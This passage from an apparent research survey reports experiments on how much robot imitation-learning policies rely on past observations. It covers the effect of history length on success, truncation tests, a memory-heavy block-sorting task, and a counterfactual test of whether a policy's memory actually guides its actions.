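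| Steps in the history | Prediction error on held-out recordings | Success (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.149 | 47.22 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 47.70 |
| 5 | 0.138 | 50.74 |
| 10 | 0.132 | 48.25 |

The longest history had the lowest error, but a history of five steps gave the highest success rate. Both training runs show the same drop in success from five steps to ten, but it is only about 2.5 points, and repeated tests of one policy differed by as much as 3.3 points. The errors are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured them on different stretches of the recordings for each history length. They suggest that a longer history helps the policy imitate the expert but makes it more sensitive to differences between the expert's runs and its own. Copying could be part of this, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

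To measure how much trained policies depended on the past, Yang and colleagues took 50 policies trained with ten steps of history and shortened that history without retraining. Success fell for all 50 with one or two steps, while five steps preserved most of it. In the setting used for the table, cutting the history to one step reduced success to 27.87%, but a policy trained with one step reached 47.22%. The first policy had therefore come to rely on history that it mostly didn't need. Its training had included predictions from every history length between one and ten, so a single step was not an unfamiliar input.

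On a task that does need memory, a long history helped much more. The robot had to sort three blocks by a fixed sequence of swaps, pressing a button after each one. The same trained policy succeeded 28% of the time with the last 8 seconds of history and 95% of the time with 146 seconds. The dataset had only 50 demonstrations of this task, but they all followed the same cycle of swaps from one of five starting orders, so the histories were unusually easy to cover. In the main failures, a block landed out of place and the policy stalled without correcting it, which fits the coverage explanation.

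The researchers also let nine runs continue after the blocks were in order. In one, a single swap was enough to sort the blocks, but the robot kept following the demonstrated sequence and made 31 swaps in total. They interpret this as the policy continuing a learned cycle beyond the length of its demonstrations. The demonstrations ended once the blocks were in order, so they contained no examples of leaving sorted blocks alone.

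### Whether the memory guides the choice

If shortening a policy's history changes its actions, the policy uses that history, but a copycat's actions would change too. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, propose a stricter test. They create two histories that lead to exactly the same present situation but require different actions. In one task, a robot has to return a block to the tray it came from, and both trays are now empty. They run the policy once with the memory from each history, using the same random numbers, and check whether each action moves the block towards the correct tray.

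Mem-0, a policy with an explicit memory, had succeeded in all 20 ordinary runs of this task. In the new test, its action changed with the memory in all 64 pairs of histories, but it chose correctly with both memories and every random seed in only 20 of them. At a later decision in a block-swapping task, the two memories always produced different movements but led to the same choice of tray.

Zhang and colleagues score only one action chunk. The ordinary success rate can be higher because a robot may correct a poor first movement when it plans again. Their test also does not measure copying directly, since a policy can choose the wrong tray for other reasons. A test for copying could use two histories that call for the same next action but end with different previous actions. If the policy's choice followed the previous action, that would be direct evidence of copying.
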